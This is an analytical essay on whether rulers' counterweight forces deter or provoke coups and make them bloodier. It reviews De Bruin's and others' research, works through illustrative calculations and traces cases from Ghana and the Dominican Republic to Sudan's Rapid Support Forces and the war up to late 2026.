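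Finding a significant effect for new militias but not for new guards does not establish that guards are safer. Suppose the estimated effect of a new militia is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.35, and that of a new guard is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4. Only the militia's effect is significant at the 5% level, but the difference between the two is 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.53, so it could easily be due to chance. New forces of any one type are also rare, so a real effect of guards could go undetected.

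### Rulers who were already in danger

According to Hamilton College (2015), De Bruin's early conference paper *Does Counterbalancing Work?* concluded that counterbalancing frequently provokes the coups it is meant to prevent. In her book she still argues that new counterweights cause coup attempts, although she concedes that the rulers who build them may be the ones already in danger.

This could produce a large effect on paper. Take 1,000 country-years, of which 200 are dangerous, with a 12% chance of an attempt, and 800 are calm, with a 2% chance. Overall there are 40 attempts, a rate of 4%. Suppose rulers create a new force in 20 of the dangerous years and 16 of the calm ones, and that these forces have no effect at all. The expected number of attempts in those 36 years is

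20 × 0.12 + 16 × 0.02 = 2.72,

or 7.6%, compared with 3.9% in the other years. New forces would seem to double the risk even though they changed nothing.

The same problem affects the breakdown by type. Böhmelt and Clayton argued that militias are quicker to raise than paramilitary forces. A frightened ruler may therefore choose a militia, and one who suspects a plot has an obvious reason to set up an intelligence service. Militias and intelligence services might then precede more coups because rulers turn to them when the risk of a coup is already higher.

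A statistical model can adjust for some of these dangers. Using monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, Gassebner and colleagues found that slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were particularly conducive to coups. All three are fairly easy to measure. Models can't easily adjust for a rumour that prompts a ruler to create a new guard within weeks, because such rumours are harder to measure.

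### Studies that find fewer attempts

Powell concluded in his dissertation that coup-proofing effectively prevents coups. According to Jin's summary of Powell's published results, paramilitary forces were associated with fewer coup attempts, but the effective number of ground forces was not significantly related to the number of attempts. If Böhmelt and Pilster are right about a tipping point at two equally strong forces, a ruler who adds a third or fourth large force may undo the benefit of the second.

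Part of the disagreement arises because "coup" can mean either an attempt or a successful takeover. Powell (2017) lists De Bruin's work among studies showing that coup-proofing can reduce the likelihood of coups. That is fair if it means successful coups, since she found that attempts fail more often, but it does not fit her results on attempts.

The clearest statistical evidence for deterrence comes from Jin's index of coup-proofing. A one-point rise on the index lowers the odds of an attempt in a given year by about 35% (coefficient −0.43), which would reduce a yearly risk of 4% to about 2.6%. When Jin compares each country only with itself at other times, the odds fall by about 44% (coefficient −0.58, standard error 0.20). The effect on attempts remains significant after controls for democracy and income.

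Jin's result does not directly contradict De Bruin's, because only eight of the index's 16 signs concern security forces. The other eight include purges, so plotters may have held back because their allies were in prison rather than because of counterweights.

Six of the signs in the index are civilian ministers in different cabinet posts. Officers often take over ministries after a successful coup, which lowers the country's score. In Pakistan, for example, the index was much higher under the elected leaders Zulfikar Ali Bhutto and Benazir Bhutto than under the generals Zia-ul-Haq and Musharraf. Further coups are also more likely soon after a coup, so low scores would go with frequent attempts even if civilian ministers deterred nobody. Jin allows for the time since the last attempt, which should remove some of this bias but perhaps not all.

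### Fewer coups but no safer rulers

Holger Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups became rarer over the period, as one would expect if coup-proofing deterred officers. But the risk that a sitting ruler would fall to a coup stayed constant, even in coup-proofed autocracies.

These findings are compatible because coups often come in cascades, in which each new ruler is weak and soon faces another attempt. Albrecht argues that sophisticated coup-proofing ends such cascades and gives rulers more time in power. A region with fewer new rulers has fewer coups, although officers remain as willing as before to stage one. Even a modest annual risk adds up over a long rule. At 2% a year, the chance of falling to a coup is about 10% over five years but 45% over thirty.

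Plotters in the region tended to attack either just after a change of ruler or when a ruler had been in power so long that he had become a lame duck. This timing also matters for De Bruin's result, because a new ruler who creates a guard in his first year is likely to face an attempt soon afterwards anyway.

Albrecht's study covers coup-proofing as a whole in one region, so it is weak evidence about guards or militias in particular. But it is a reason not to treat a ruler's long reign as proof that officers have given up on coups.

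### Ghana and Mali

De Bruin compares four rulers who built new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s. Soldiers overthrew two of them, Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Modibo Keïta of Mali. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro of Cuba stayed in power.

Nkrumah built up his presidential guard, the President's Own Guard Regiment, with Russian help. On 24 February 1966, while he was on his way to Hanoi, soldiers and police led by Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka and others took power. The guard resisted at Flagstaff House, the president's residence, but gave up the same day.

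The political scientist Robert Dowse doubts that money was the main motive, since neither the army nor the police was badly paid or equipped by African standards. He thinks the plotters acted mainly because they feared the guard might replace regular units as the president's favourite, and because they resented his interference. General Joseph Ankrah, who headed the new government, accused Nkrumah of forming an unconstitutional "private army" to counterbalance the armed forces, according to Africa Report (1966).

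Ghana looks like an exception to De Bruin's breakdown by type of counterweight, in which presidential guards do not significantly raise the risk of coup attempts. One reason may be that Nkrumah was also planning a militia. After Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence in November 1965, he asked parliament to authorise a popular militia, officially to help free that country. De Bruin writes, in a passage of her book reprinted in *Erica De Bruin's How to Prevent Coups* (2020), that the militia would also have countered the army. Meanwhile, rumours were spreading that Nkrumah would enlarge the guard yet again, and officers took his plans as evidence that he meant to replace them.

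Officers in Ghana were reacting to what the guard might become and to a militia that Nkrumah had only proposed. A statistical test of coup attempts in the year after a ruler creates a force can miss both reactions, because the guard was already several years old and the militia did not yet exist. Ghana is good evidence for pre-emption, but it provides little evidence about whether an established guard of fixed size provokes coups.

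The plotters also had other motives. Kotoka said they had acted partly because Nkrumah wanted to send the army to fight in Rhodesia. The South African writer Ruth First recounts that Nkrumah blamed foreign embassies. Officers who have just seized power have reason to present themselves as defenders of the constitution, so Ankrah's complaint about the guard deserves some caution. But Dowse's reading does not depend on the complaint, and the plotters seem unlikely to have invented a private army when the guard had just been shooting at them.

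Mali fits the breakdown by type of force better. Keïta relied on a popular militia, the type of force that De Bruin's data link to more coup attempts, and in her comparison it added to the army's grievances. In November 1968 young officers led by Lieutenant Moussa Traoré overthrew him, and the militia did not prevent it.

### Sierra Leone and Cuba

According to The Strategy Bridge, Stevens and Castro both created paramilitary police forces. De Bruin's cases suggest that officers resent such forces less than other counterweights. But the two rulers differed from Nkrumah and Keïta in other ways.

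Stevens did face a coup attempt in March 1971, when the head of his army, Brigadier John Bangura, tried to overthrow him and failed. Stevens had Bangura executed, which removed the army's most dangerous general before the armed police became a serious rival to it. He also brought in soldiers from neighbouring Guinea, who protected him while he strengthened the police. He stayed in power until he retired in 1985.

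Castro had even less to fear from resentful officers. His guerrillas had defeated the old army in the war that brought him to power in January 1959, and he dissolved what was left of it. His brother Raúl commanded the new army, whose officers owed their careers to the revolution. An American-backed invasion by Cuban exiles in 1961 also gave the government a good public reason to arm more people.

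Cuba complicates the comparison by type, because Castro also armed a mass militia from 1959 onwards and it did not enrage the army. Batista's officers, who might have objected, had already lost the war against Castro, and that probably mattered more than the type of counterweight.

### Building after a failed coup

The order of events in Sierra Leone suggests that a ruler can divide the armed forces more safely at some times than at others. Artem Kyzym of the University of Gothenburg develops this idea in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in November 2025. Kyzym asks why dictators often manage to build rival forces even though the army may retaliate, and proposes that they do more of this after a coup has failed.

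A failed coup exposes some of the ruler's enemies and gives the ruler a pretext to remove them. The remaining officers have seen how failed plotters are treated, and few will risk approaching a colleague about another plot while investigators are still making arrests. In the invented example, the officers' chance of success might fall from 50% to 30% before the guard has recruited anyone. An immediate coup would then be worth −5.4, so they would accept the new guard.

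Kyzym tests the argument with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in counterbalancing after failed coups with the change over the same period in autocracies that had none. If rulers who survived a coup added 0.3 forces on average and the others added 0.1, the estimated effect would be 0.2. Kyzym finds a statistically significant but moderate effect, and uses Sierra Leone and Turkey as examples. The Turkish government put the gendarmerie fully under the interior ministry less than two weeks after the failed coup of July 2016.

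The test supports the claim that dictators build more counterweights after a failed coup. It doesn't show whether building them is safer at that time, since a ruler might do so simply out of fear. Gassebner and colleagues also find that earlier coups are among the strongest predictors of new ones, so any safe period may be short.

Kyzym's finding means that De Bruin's estimate could be too high or too low. If rulers build counterweights after failed coups, and failed coups tend to precede further attempts, the estimate will overstate how much new counterweights provoke coups. But if rulers choose to build when the army is too weak to retaliate, it will understate the danger of building at other times. Nkrumah planned the militia and a larger guard while the officers who felt threatened by them still commanded troops.

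### How many extra attempts a ruler can afford

De Bruin warns that counterbalancing may ultimately make regimes less secure, even though it makes coups harder to carry out. Whether it does depends on the size of the two effects. Since the ruler's yearly risk is the attempt rate times the success rate, the ruler breaks even when

new attempt rate / old attempt rate = old success rate / new success rate.

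If a counterweight lowers the success rate of coup attempts from 50% to 30%, attempts can become two thirds more frequent (0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.67) before the ruler is more likely to be overthrown. The average rate of attempts, 4% a year, could therefore rise to about 6.7%.

The margin is much smaller if the counterweight is less effective. If it lowers the success rate only from 50% to 42%, as calculated from Powell's coefficient for the effective number of forces, a rise in attempts of more than about 19% would increase the number of successful coups.

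An increase in coup attempts is less dangerous to the ruler if it lasts only a year. Suppose the chance of an attempt doubles to 8% while the new guard is in training and cannot yet affect the outcome. The ruler's risk of being overthrown that year is 4% instead of 2%. In later years the chance of an attempt returns to 4%, and the finished guard lowers the risk to 0.04 × 0.3 = 1.2%. That saves 0.8 points a year, so the ruler needs two and a half years to make up the 2 points added in the first year, or five years if attempts triple instead of doubling. A ruler who can build the guard when the army is unable to strike back makes up the added risk sooner. A ruler who expects to leave office in two years should probably not start building one.

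Even at the break-even point, where the ruler is no more likely to fall than before, the country has more coup attempts. With a 6.7% yearly chance of an attempt and a 30% chance that it succeeds, the yearly chance of a failed coup rises from 2% to about 4.7%.

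## Do counterweights make coups bloodier?

The harm that extra failed coups do to a country depends on how many people die in them and on what follows. Three outcomes are easy to confuse: deaths during the attempt, a civil war that grows out of it, and repression by whoever holds power afterwards. Some datasets mix them. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) uses a single death figure for people killed during a coup and ousted leaders or plotters executed later. Under that rule, Major Giroldi and the nine others whom Noriega's men executed after the fighting ended in 1989 count as deaths in the Panamanian coup.

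### Why plotters avoid shooting

Most units want to be on the winning side, so plotters do best if they can appear to be winning without having to fight. Killing other soldiers makes it harder to win over the rest. The dead have friends and classmates in units that have not yet chosen a side, and commanders who could have accepted a new government begin to fear it. The plotters' own men may also refuse to fire.

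Bloodshed can backfire on the plotters under the earlier rule for when a unit resists. An ordinary army unit fought for the ruler only if the ruler's chance of survival was above 0.875, because it expected the plotters to treat it nearly as well (*S* = 10, *L* = 6, *J* = 8). If the plotters kill some of its men and it then expects reprisals that lower *J* to 0, its threshold falls to 6/16, or 0.375, so a unit that would have stayed out may fight.

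A counterweight is in this position before anyone fires a shot, because it expects the plotters to disband it (the commitment problem). In the earlier example, the guard fights if the ruler's chance of survival is above 0.25, while an ordinary army unit fights only if it is above 0.875. The rebels also have reason to hold out, since they face prison or execution. Suppose they surrender only once the ruler's chance passes 0.8. Then the rebels and the army unit never both want to fight, because the rebels surrender before the unit is willing to fight. But the rebels and the guard will both fight on at any chance between 0.25 and 0.8.

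There is good reason to expect more bloodshed where rulers have counterweights. In *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, a summary of planned research, De Bruin (2016) expected to document a link between the number of security forces a regime has and the violence of coup attempts against it.

### Deaths during the attempt

In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) found that coup attempts against rulers with counterweights were no more violent than attempts against rulers without them. She measured violence by the number of deaths, using new data on 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. People died in just under half of the attempts.

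Since the result went against her own earlier expectation, wishful analysis is an unlikely explanation for it. But 377 coups are too few to reveal a small effect. If half of them were against rulers with counterweights, and about half in each group were deadly, a simple comparison of the two shares would have a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.25/188 + 0.25/189) ≈ 0.10,

or ten percentage points either way. A counterweight that raised the share of deadly attempts from 45% to 50% could easily escape notice. De Bruin's own analysis is more elaborate than this, but the small number of coups limits it too.

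The type of regime made a clearer difference. Coups against military regimes were less violent than coups against civilian dictatorships. De Bruin argues that military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed and are more sensitive to the consequences of suppressing it violently. They also tend to fare better after losing power than other authoritarian leaders, so they have less reason to hold on to it by any means. In the decision rule, a general who expects a comfortable retirement has a higher *J* than a civilian dictator who expects prison.

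Coups by senior officers were also less bloody than those by junior officers and enlisted men, probably because a general can order units to stay in barracks and credibly announce that he has won. Senior Private Ochuka, who led the Kenyan rebels in 1982, ranked too low to do either.

Counterweights may add few deaths because many of them never fight. Their commanders may join the plot or wait to see who wins. A guard that does fight may also convince the rebels within hours that they have lost, shortening a battle that would otherwise have spread. These effects could offset the extra deaths when a guard holds out, but the death figures alone are not enough to tell whether they do.

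### From coup to civil war

De Bruin estimates that about 25% of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup. The share of coups that lead to civil war is a different figure. Suppose there were 120 civil wars between 1950 and 2010, so that 30 of them began this way. Powell and Thyne list 457 coup attempts in those years, of which 230 failed. About 7% of all attempts, or 13% of the failed ones, would then have led to civil war.

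According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin's book likewise finds that coup attempts are not particularly likely to cause civil wars, but that an armed counterweight raises the risk. Because the risk starts low, even a large proportional increase can leave war unlikely. If half of the attempts in the example were against rulers with counterweights, and a counterweight doubled the risk, the chance of war would be about 4.4% without one and 8.8% with one.

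Counterweights could raise the risk of war without contradicting her finding on deaths. In this example, they add four or five wars for every hundred coup attempts. Some of those attempts would have been deadly anyway, so the share of deadly attempts would hardly change. Most of a war's victims also die after the coup attempt is over. But those few wars could matter more to the population than all the other attempts together.

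De Bruin argues that coups are most likely to turn into sustained, two-sided violence where several independent forces are stationed near the centres of power. Independence and a location near those centres are also what make a force a counterweight.

How long the fighting lasts also depends on the size of the counterweight. Political Violence at a Glance's *Sudan's Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?* (2023) points out that most such forces are equipped only to repel a coup or keep internal order, but Sudan's Rapid Support Forces had around 100,000 personnel and could fight a long war.

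### Santo Domingo, 1963 and 1965

De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, one bloodless and one that became a civil war. The country's strongest counterweight was the Armed Forces Training Center (CEFA in Spanish). The dictator Rafael Trujillo had created it to protect his family's rule and watch over the army, navy and air force.

*Power Pack*, a US Army history by Yates, describes CEFA in the mid-1960s as an elite force of nearly 2,000 infantry, with tanks and artillery that regular units lacked. Its base at San Isidro, less than ten miles east of the capital, adjoined an air base. Together the two bases had 4,000 armed men, all the tanks in the armed forces and most of the aircraft. The regular services had more troops, but most were poorly trained and scattered around the country.

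Juan Bosch, a left-of-centre writer, won the presidency by a margin of two to one after Trujillo's assassination. He soon alienated the Church, conservatives and much of the officer corps. On 25 September 1963 Colonel Elías Wessin y Wessin, the commander of CEFA, led the coup that overthrew him.

In *The Political Role of the Dominican Armed Forces*, Lowenthal again argued that the coup came from manoeuvring inside the military and had little to do with ideology. Other scholars disagree. Either way, the force best able to stop the coup was on the plotters' side. Bosch had many voters but no comparable force, and went into exile.

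Wessin, now a general, became the main armed support of the civilian government that followed. Its leader, Donald Reid Cabral, at first courted Wessin with better food and housing for his men. Reid later let it be known that he regarded their alliance as temporary. He meant to please the regular army, but he offended Wessin.

Many of the younger officers wanted Bosch back. The government had dismissed eighteen pro-Bosch lieutenants and captains soon after the 1963 coup, but they kept plotting. On 22 April 1965 Reid dismissed seven more officers. Two days later he sent the army's chief of staff to remove another four, but the plotters arrested the chief of staff.

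By that afternoon, between 1,000 and 1,500 soldiers had joined the revolt. A CEFA unit attached to the palace guard recaptured the radio station, and Reid gave the rebels until six the next morning to surrender. The rebels entered the capital during the night and gave weapons to civilians. By Sunday morning, the American embassy was receiving reports that up to two-thirds of the army in and around the city had rebelled.

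Reid put Wessin in charge of the armed forces ministry, but Wessin stayed at San Isidro. He did not know how many rebels there were, and he would lose his power if he lost his tanks. He also suspected that the air force next door might turn on him, since its chief had refused to fight the rebels. Reid agreed to resign, and rebel troops captured him at the palace. Up to this point, Reid's fall could have been another fairly quiet coup.

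Then the rebels installed a provisional president and prepared to bring Bosch home from Puerto Rico. Wessin had personally overthrown Bosch and considered him a communist. The air force chief also turned against the revolt, and late on Sunday afternoon his planes attacked the palace, two rebel camps and positions near a bridge. Yates writes that these attacks turned the coup into a civil war. The American embassy, which also feared a communist takeover, had reluctantly supported the attacks.

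More civilians joined the rebels, some of whom took the families of air force pilots hostage. American officers arranged four ceasefires on the Monday, but none led to talks because whichever side thought it was winning saw little reason to negotiate. The United States soon sent marines and paratroopers, and the war did not formally end until September.

CEFA existed during both coups, so its presence alone cannot explain why only the second led to war. In 1963 the losing side had almost no organised armed force. In 1965 CEFA and the air force had tanks and planes, while the rebels had both trained soldiers and thousands of armed civilians, so neither side could win quickly.

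Both sides in 1965 also had more to fear from defeat. The rebel officers had seen Reid dismiss their colleagues for plotting and could expect worse now that they had arrested him. Wessin, CEFA's commander, had deposed Bosch, the rebels' choice for president, and could hardly expect Bosch to leave him in command of the country's tanks. A rebel offer to spare CEFA would therefore have faced an extreme commitment problem.

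Wessin let Reid, the ruler his counterweight was supporting, fall and fought over who would replace him. The case fits the idea that a threatened force will resist, but rulers who pay for such a force cannot assume that it will fight for them.

### Divided countries

Ethnic or political divisions might explain both the counterweights and the wars. A ruler from a small ethnic group may build a separate force because most of the army belongs to a rival group. If a coup then becomes a war, the two groups might have fought even if all the troops had been under a single command.

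Deep divisions within a country could produce a misleading link between counterweights and war, as could rulers building new forces because they already expect a coup. Suppose 12% of coup attempts lead to war in deeply divided countries and 3% elsewhere, whether or not the ruler has a counterweight. If rulers have counterweights in 75 of 100 attempts in divided countries and in 25 of 100 elsewhere, about 9.8% of attempts against rulers with counterweights lead to war, compared with 5.3% of attempts against rulers without them.

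If deep social divisions produced both counterweights and violence, coup attempts against rulers with counterweights should cause more deaths, but De Bruin found no such difference. This gives some reason to doubt that divisions are the whole explanation. However, they may matter less on the first day, when a few hundred soldiers are fighting over a palace, than later, when each side needs recruits and territory, so the objection remains serious for civil wars.

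Dominican politics was divided, and the plotters included supporters of Bosch, supporters of the former president Joaquín Balaguer, and generals who wanted their own junta. But Trujillo had created CEFA before Bosch and Balaguer became rivals for power, so their rivalry cannot explain why it existed. Without CEFA's tanks and men, the rebels might well have taken the capital before anyone could organise a war against them. However, the air force, which struck first, could still have bombed them.

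Wars can also lead to coups. Sudduth points out in *Who punishes the leader?* that leaders fighting a civil war face threats from their own regime as well as from the rebels. In Niger, soldiers angry about a losing war attacked the capital in 2026. A ruler at war may also raise militias to fight insurgents, so a war can precede both the counterweight and the coup.

Researchers have only recently begun to study the links between coups and civil wars systematically. Hendrickson (2015), in *Parsing the Relationship Between Coup Attempts and Civil Conflict Onsets*, called them largely unexplored in empirical work, because scholars had studied coups and civil wars separately. There is therefore less evidence that counterweights raise the risk of civil war than that they make coups fail, and the evidence on civil war depends heavily on De Bruin's work.

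### Repression afterwards

A bloodless coup can still have a harsh aftermath. The Dominican officers who overthrew Bosch in 1963 declared his constitution void and banned communist activities. In *Repression after Coups*, Aaskoven and Bjørnskov studied coups in Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920 and found that repression increased most after the overthrow of left-wing governments. They argue that such governments often have the support of organisations that can mobilise many people, which gives the new rulers more opposition to suppress.

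*Differences Matter* uses data from 1960 to 2010 on physical integrity rights, which protect people from abuses such as torture and political killing. Respect for these rights fell when a coup replaced a democracy with a non-democratic regime, although the effect faded over time. In the year after a successful coup, civilian-led regimes were more repressive than military autocracies.

Much of the violence in Bolivia in November 2019 came after President Evo Morales resigned under pressure from the army. Whether his removal was a coup is disputed. De Bruin, in *Coups, protests, and violence*, expected the violence to continue because both the new government and the protesters had reasons to keep confronting each other.

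Rulers who survive a coup also punish people who had no part in it. De Bruin notes that after the failed coup of 2016, the Turkish government purged the army, arrested political opponents and closed media organisations. If counterweights make more coups fail, they make repression by surviving rulers more common and repression by victorious plotters rarer. Whether the population fares worse under the surviving ruler or the plotters depends on the two governments, but a surviving ruler still has the guard to help with arrests.

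## Sudan: from counterweight to rival army

Omar al-Bashir, who took power in Sudan in a 1989 coup, built the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) partly to protect himself from the regular army. In April 2019 the RSF joined the army in removing him, and four years later the two forces went to war with each other. By then the RSF's commander had recruits, money and foreign partners that no ruler in Khartoum could take away.

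### From Darfur militia to official force

*Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir* (Kurtz 2024) traces the division of Sudan's security forces to Jaafar Nimeiri, who set up competing security organisations after his own coup in 1969 to prevent another. Since the 1980s governments have also used ethnic militias against rebels in the outlying regions, partly because they could deny responsibility for what the militias did. These denials became less credible once militia leaders such as Musa Hilal declared that they had acted on government orders and asked for official status (Small Arms Survey, *Remote-control breakdown*, 2017).

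When a rebellion began in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2003, Bashir's government relied on Arab militias known locally as the Janjaweed, which also attacked non-Arab civilians. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, became an important militia leader during the worst of the violence. He later rebelled briefly, then returned to the government's side and in 2008 became security adviser to the governor of South Darfur, so Bashir had early warning that Hemedti's loyalty depended on rewards.

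In 2013 Bashir turned the militias into the RSF, made Hemedti its commander, and placed it under the National Intelligence and Security Service (NISS). He had good reason to want cheap soldiers, since Sudan had lost about 70% of its state revenue when the oil-rich south seceded in 2011. The RSF and army units drove the rebel groups out of Darfur in two offensives in 2014 and 2015.

Bashir also wanted the RSF to balance both the army and NISS, according to *Surviving revolution and democratisation* (Verhoeven, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers, intelligence officers and politicians. NISS had become the regime's main protector, and had saved it when Darfur rebels attacked the capital in 2008. A third force would keep Bashir from depending too heavily on NISS.

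Recruitment was Bashir's weakest tie to the new force from the beginning. Most of the RSF's commanders came from Hemedti's tribe, the Rizeigat, and his brother Abdel Rahim was his deputy. The Saudi kings also filled a force with tribesmen, but they put a prince in command and paid the tribes themselves. In Sudan, Hemedti both recruited and commanded the men, and he was soon paying them too.

### Gold and Yemen

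The RSF policed Sudan's borders, which gave it a position in the gold trade from Darfur to the Gulf. Al-Junaid, a company run by Abdel Rahim Dagalo, mined and exported gold. Then Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) needed infantry for their war in Yemen. The RSF sent large numbers of men, and the two governments paid well for them.

This weakened the second tie, pay. A ruler can threaten to stop paying a force, but the threat is empty if the force can earn its wages elsewhere. The RSF paid relatively well, and many young men, including some from Chad and South Sudan, joined mainly for the money. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also have a large economy of their own, but Hemedti's was a family business.

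Control over arms probably weakened along with control over pay, since a commander with cash and allies abroad can buy vehicles and weapons without going through the army. Small Arms Survey describes links between the RSF, the UAE, Wagner and the Libyan National Army, which controls eastern Libya.

Army commanders warned Bashir that he was creating a "state within the state". He took no interest, so the generals began to protect themselves by expanding the army's companies in livestock, telecommunications and other trades. At first they sometimes had Bashir's permission, but they increasingly acted without it. One officer called this "economic defence". The counterweight had therefore also weakened Bashir's control over the army.

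### The law of 2017

In 2017 parliament passed a law that moved the RSF from NISS to the president. The law let him appoint the commander and merge the force with the army when required, according to Dabanga's *Draft bill to give Sudanese President sway over RSF militia*. Some members complained that the text left unclear whether the RSF belonged to the army. Hemedti told the press that it was now "a semi-independent force" and might one day have air or marine units.

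The law also made the RSF subject to the Armed Forces Law, but under the president's direct command, as Sudan Tribune explains. This formally tightened Bashir's control, and Kurtz calls the RSF effectively his personal guard from then on. But Bashir had also removed the one agency that supervised Hemedti from day to day. That year the authorities also arrested Musa Hilal, Hemedti's most prominent rival among the Darfur militia leaders. The remaining tie of command ran through Bashir personally, so it would last only while he held power.

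### Why the RSF did not save Bashir

Protests over bread prices began in December 2018 and grew into a nationwide movement against the regime. On 6 April 2019 crowds started a sit-in outside army headquarters in Khartoum. Junior officers disobeyed orders and protected the protesters from the riot police. Bashir told units of the Popular Defence Forces, an older militia stationed south of the capital, to clear the sit-in, but senior army commanders physically stopped them from deploying.

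On 11 April the army, NISS and the RSF removed Bashir together. Verhoeven finds that Hemedti and the head of NISS, Salah Gosh, had decided the regime was beyond saving and wanted a good position in whatever replaced it. The army's generals then joined them, partly because they feared the two men would act first.

Hemedti had little to gain from defending Bashir. He would have had to fire on huge crowds, and perhaps on soldiers who sided with them. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, his paymasters, had decided to stop supporting Bashir, whom they considered unreliable. If Hemedti changed sides, he could expect to keep his men, his gold and his Gulf backers, and he might rise further.

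An independent income makes a large difference under the earlier rule for when a unit resists, in which a guard facing disbandment had a threshold of only 0.25. Suppose a guard has its own money and too many men for anyone to disband easily, so that its position under the new rulers (*J*) is worth 7 instead of −2. With *S* still at 10 and *L* at 6, its threshold is

(7 + 6) / (10 + 6) ≈ 0.81,

almost as high as that of the ordinary army unit. The commitment problem had been supposed to bind the RSF to Bashir. It no longer did, because Hemedti could enforce his own bargain with the plotters.

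The RSF was one of three forces that abandoned Bashir, and he might have fallen even if it had stayed loyal. Kurtz thinks all three acted together largely to avoid fighting one another, which would have endangered their privileges. Bashir had divided his forces so evenly that any one of them that defended him would have risked a war with the others.

### Partners after Bashir

General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan of the army became head of the ruling military council, and Hemedti became his deputy. In July 2019 the council deleted the article that placed the RSF under the Armed Forces Law, removing the last legal tie between the two forces. Burhan probably accepted this because he could not govern without Hemedti's cooperation.

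A massacre kept the partnership together for a while. On 3 June 2019 security forces, mostly from the RSF, destroyed the protest camp outside army headquarters and killed more than 120 people. Burhan's council had approved the operation. Verhoeven reports evidence that army leaders may have set a trap for the RSF by encouraging it to go in and then withholding much of the support they had promised. Hemedti got most of the blame. He faced possible prosecution under a civilian government and had few foreign friends outside the region, so he needed Burhan's protection.

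Hemedti's RSF kept growing, almost tripling its personnel within four years by the estimates Kurtz cites. Kurtz also puts the RSF's share of Sudan's economy at almost half and the army's at about a quarter. Sudanese economic data are too poor for much confidence in either figure, but no finance minister could cut off Hemedti's funds.

From August 2019 the generals shared power with civilians under Prime Minister Abdalla Hamdok. In December 2019 one civilian leader warned that pushing the military out altogether could set the army and the RSF fighting "even here in Khartoum". The two forces removed the civilians from power on 25 October 2021, arresting Hamdok and other politicians, and Burhan declared a state of emergency.

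The coup removed the generals' common opponent but did not give them a working government. Demonstrations continued, foreign donors suspended billions of dollars in aid, and few credible civilians would serve as ministers. Each general then looked for allies against the other. Burhan brought thousands of supporters of Bashir's old party, who regarded Hemedti as a traitor, back into the civil service and the courts. Hemedti began to present himself as a supporter of democracy and courted the parties he had helped to overthrow.

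### A merger neither side could trust

On 5 December 2022 both generals signed a framework agreement for a civilian government. It left five questions for later, among them how to reform the security forces and, above all, how to merge the RSF into the army.

The army and the RSF disagreed over how long their merger should take and who should command the RSF in the meantime. Kurtz cites reports that the army at first accepted a plan to integrate the RSF in phases over ten years, then distanced itself from it at the end of March 2023. The army wanted about two years. It also wanted the RSF to come under its own commander-in-chief, Burhan, while Hemedti wanted to answer to a civilian head of state until the merger was complete.

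The underlying issue in both disputes was who would be stronger during the merger. In an invented example, control of the state is worth 10, each side would lose 3 by fighting, and each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 to each side, and an equal share of power is worth 5, so both should prefer a deal.

If the merger is quick, army officers soon control the RSF's units and pay. The RSF's chance of winning a later war falls to, say, 10%, which makes fighting worth 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2. The army could then take everything, and the RSF would not resist. So Hemedti should accept the deal only if he thinks the army is at least 40% likely to keep its word.

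If the merger is slow, the RSF keeps its own commanders and goes on recruiting. Suppose this raises its chance of winning a war to 80%. Fighting would then be worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 to the army. The army could now lose everything without a fight, so Burhan needs the same 40% confidence in Hemedti. Shortening the timetable reassures the army but frightens the RSF, and lengthening it does the reverse.

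An outside guarantor might have given each side more confidence in a deal. But the United Nations and African Union peacekeeping force in Darfur had ended its mission in December 2020, and the UN political mission that followed had no troops. Kurtz concludes that without third parties neither general could credibly promise to honour a deal. The army could not solve the problem by dismissing Hemedti either, because the RSF had become too strong for anyone to take control of it by replacing its leaders.

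### 15 April 2023

In the weeks before the war, both forces moved troops to strategic places. Each could have been preparing to defend itself, but the other could not be sure. Mediators were still at work the night before the war began, and seemed to be succeeding.

Fighting began in Khartoum on the morning of 15 April. RSF fighters broke into the guest house where Burhan was staying, and he escaped with difficulty to the nearby military headquarters. The RSF had weapons depots all over the capital, so the counterweight's position near the centres of power now helped it attack the head of state.

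Nobody has established who fired first. Political Violence at a Glance treats the events as a failed coup by Burhan's deputy, and *Why Militia Politics Is Preventing Democratization and Stability in Sudan* (Bolte 2023) also describes an RSF assault. But some of Kurtz's sources suggest that army generals and figures from Bashir's party struck first, because they expected to lose power to a civilian government or an RSF coup. If so, the war began as an attempt to break the RSF as a counterweight to the army. The RSF's preparations fit either account, since a force would also stock weapons if it expected to be attacked.

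Burhan later ordered the RSF dissolved, and its leaders replied that he had no constitutional authority to do so. By then he could enforce the order only by defeating the RSF militarily.

### The war to late 2026

The RSF held much of Khartoum until the army retook the city in the spring of 2025. In October 2025 the army withdrew from El Fasher, its last major stronghold in Darfur, after an 18-month siege. The RSF and allied militias killed more than 6,000 people there in the first three days, according to CSIS's *The Sudan War in 10 Charts*. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab estimates that at least 60,000 had died by the end of December. In February 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found that the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide.

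El Fasher's fall left the RSF in control of almost all of Darfur, while the army held the north, east and centre. Since July 2026 the army has been advancing through Kordofan, the region between them. It broke the siege of El Obeid, and by 17 November it was about 60 kilometres from Al-Nuhud, an important RSF base, according to Global Rift's *Sudan's Army Is Winning Back Kordofan. Peace Is No Closer* (2026). *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026) reports that the RSF was making small gains in the south-east in late November.

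Several RSF commanders have changed sides. In mid-November Ahmed Hasab Al-Rasoul, a commander in North Darfur, announced that he was leaving. Edwards (2026), in *Are defections, battlefield losses beginning to unravel Sudan's RSF?*, links such defections to tribal divisions and discontent within the leadership. Hemedti recruits through tribes and wages, and he is finding that men recruited this way may leave for a better offer.

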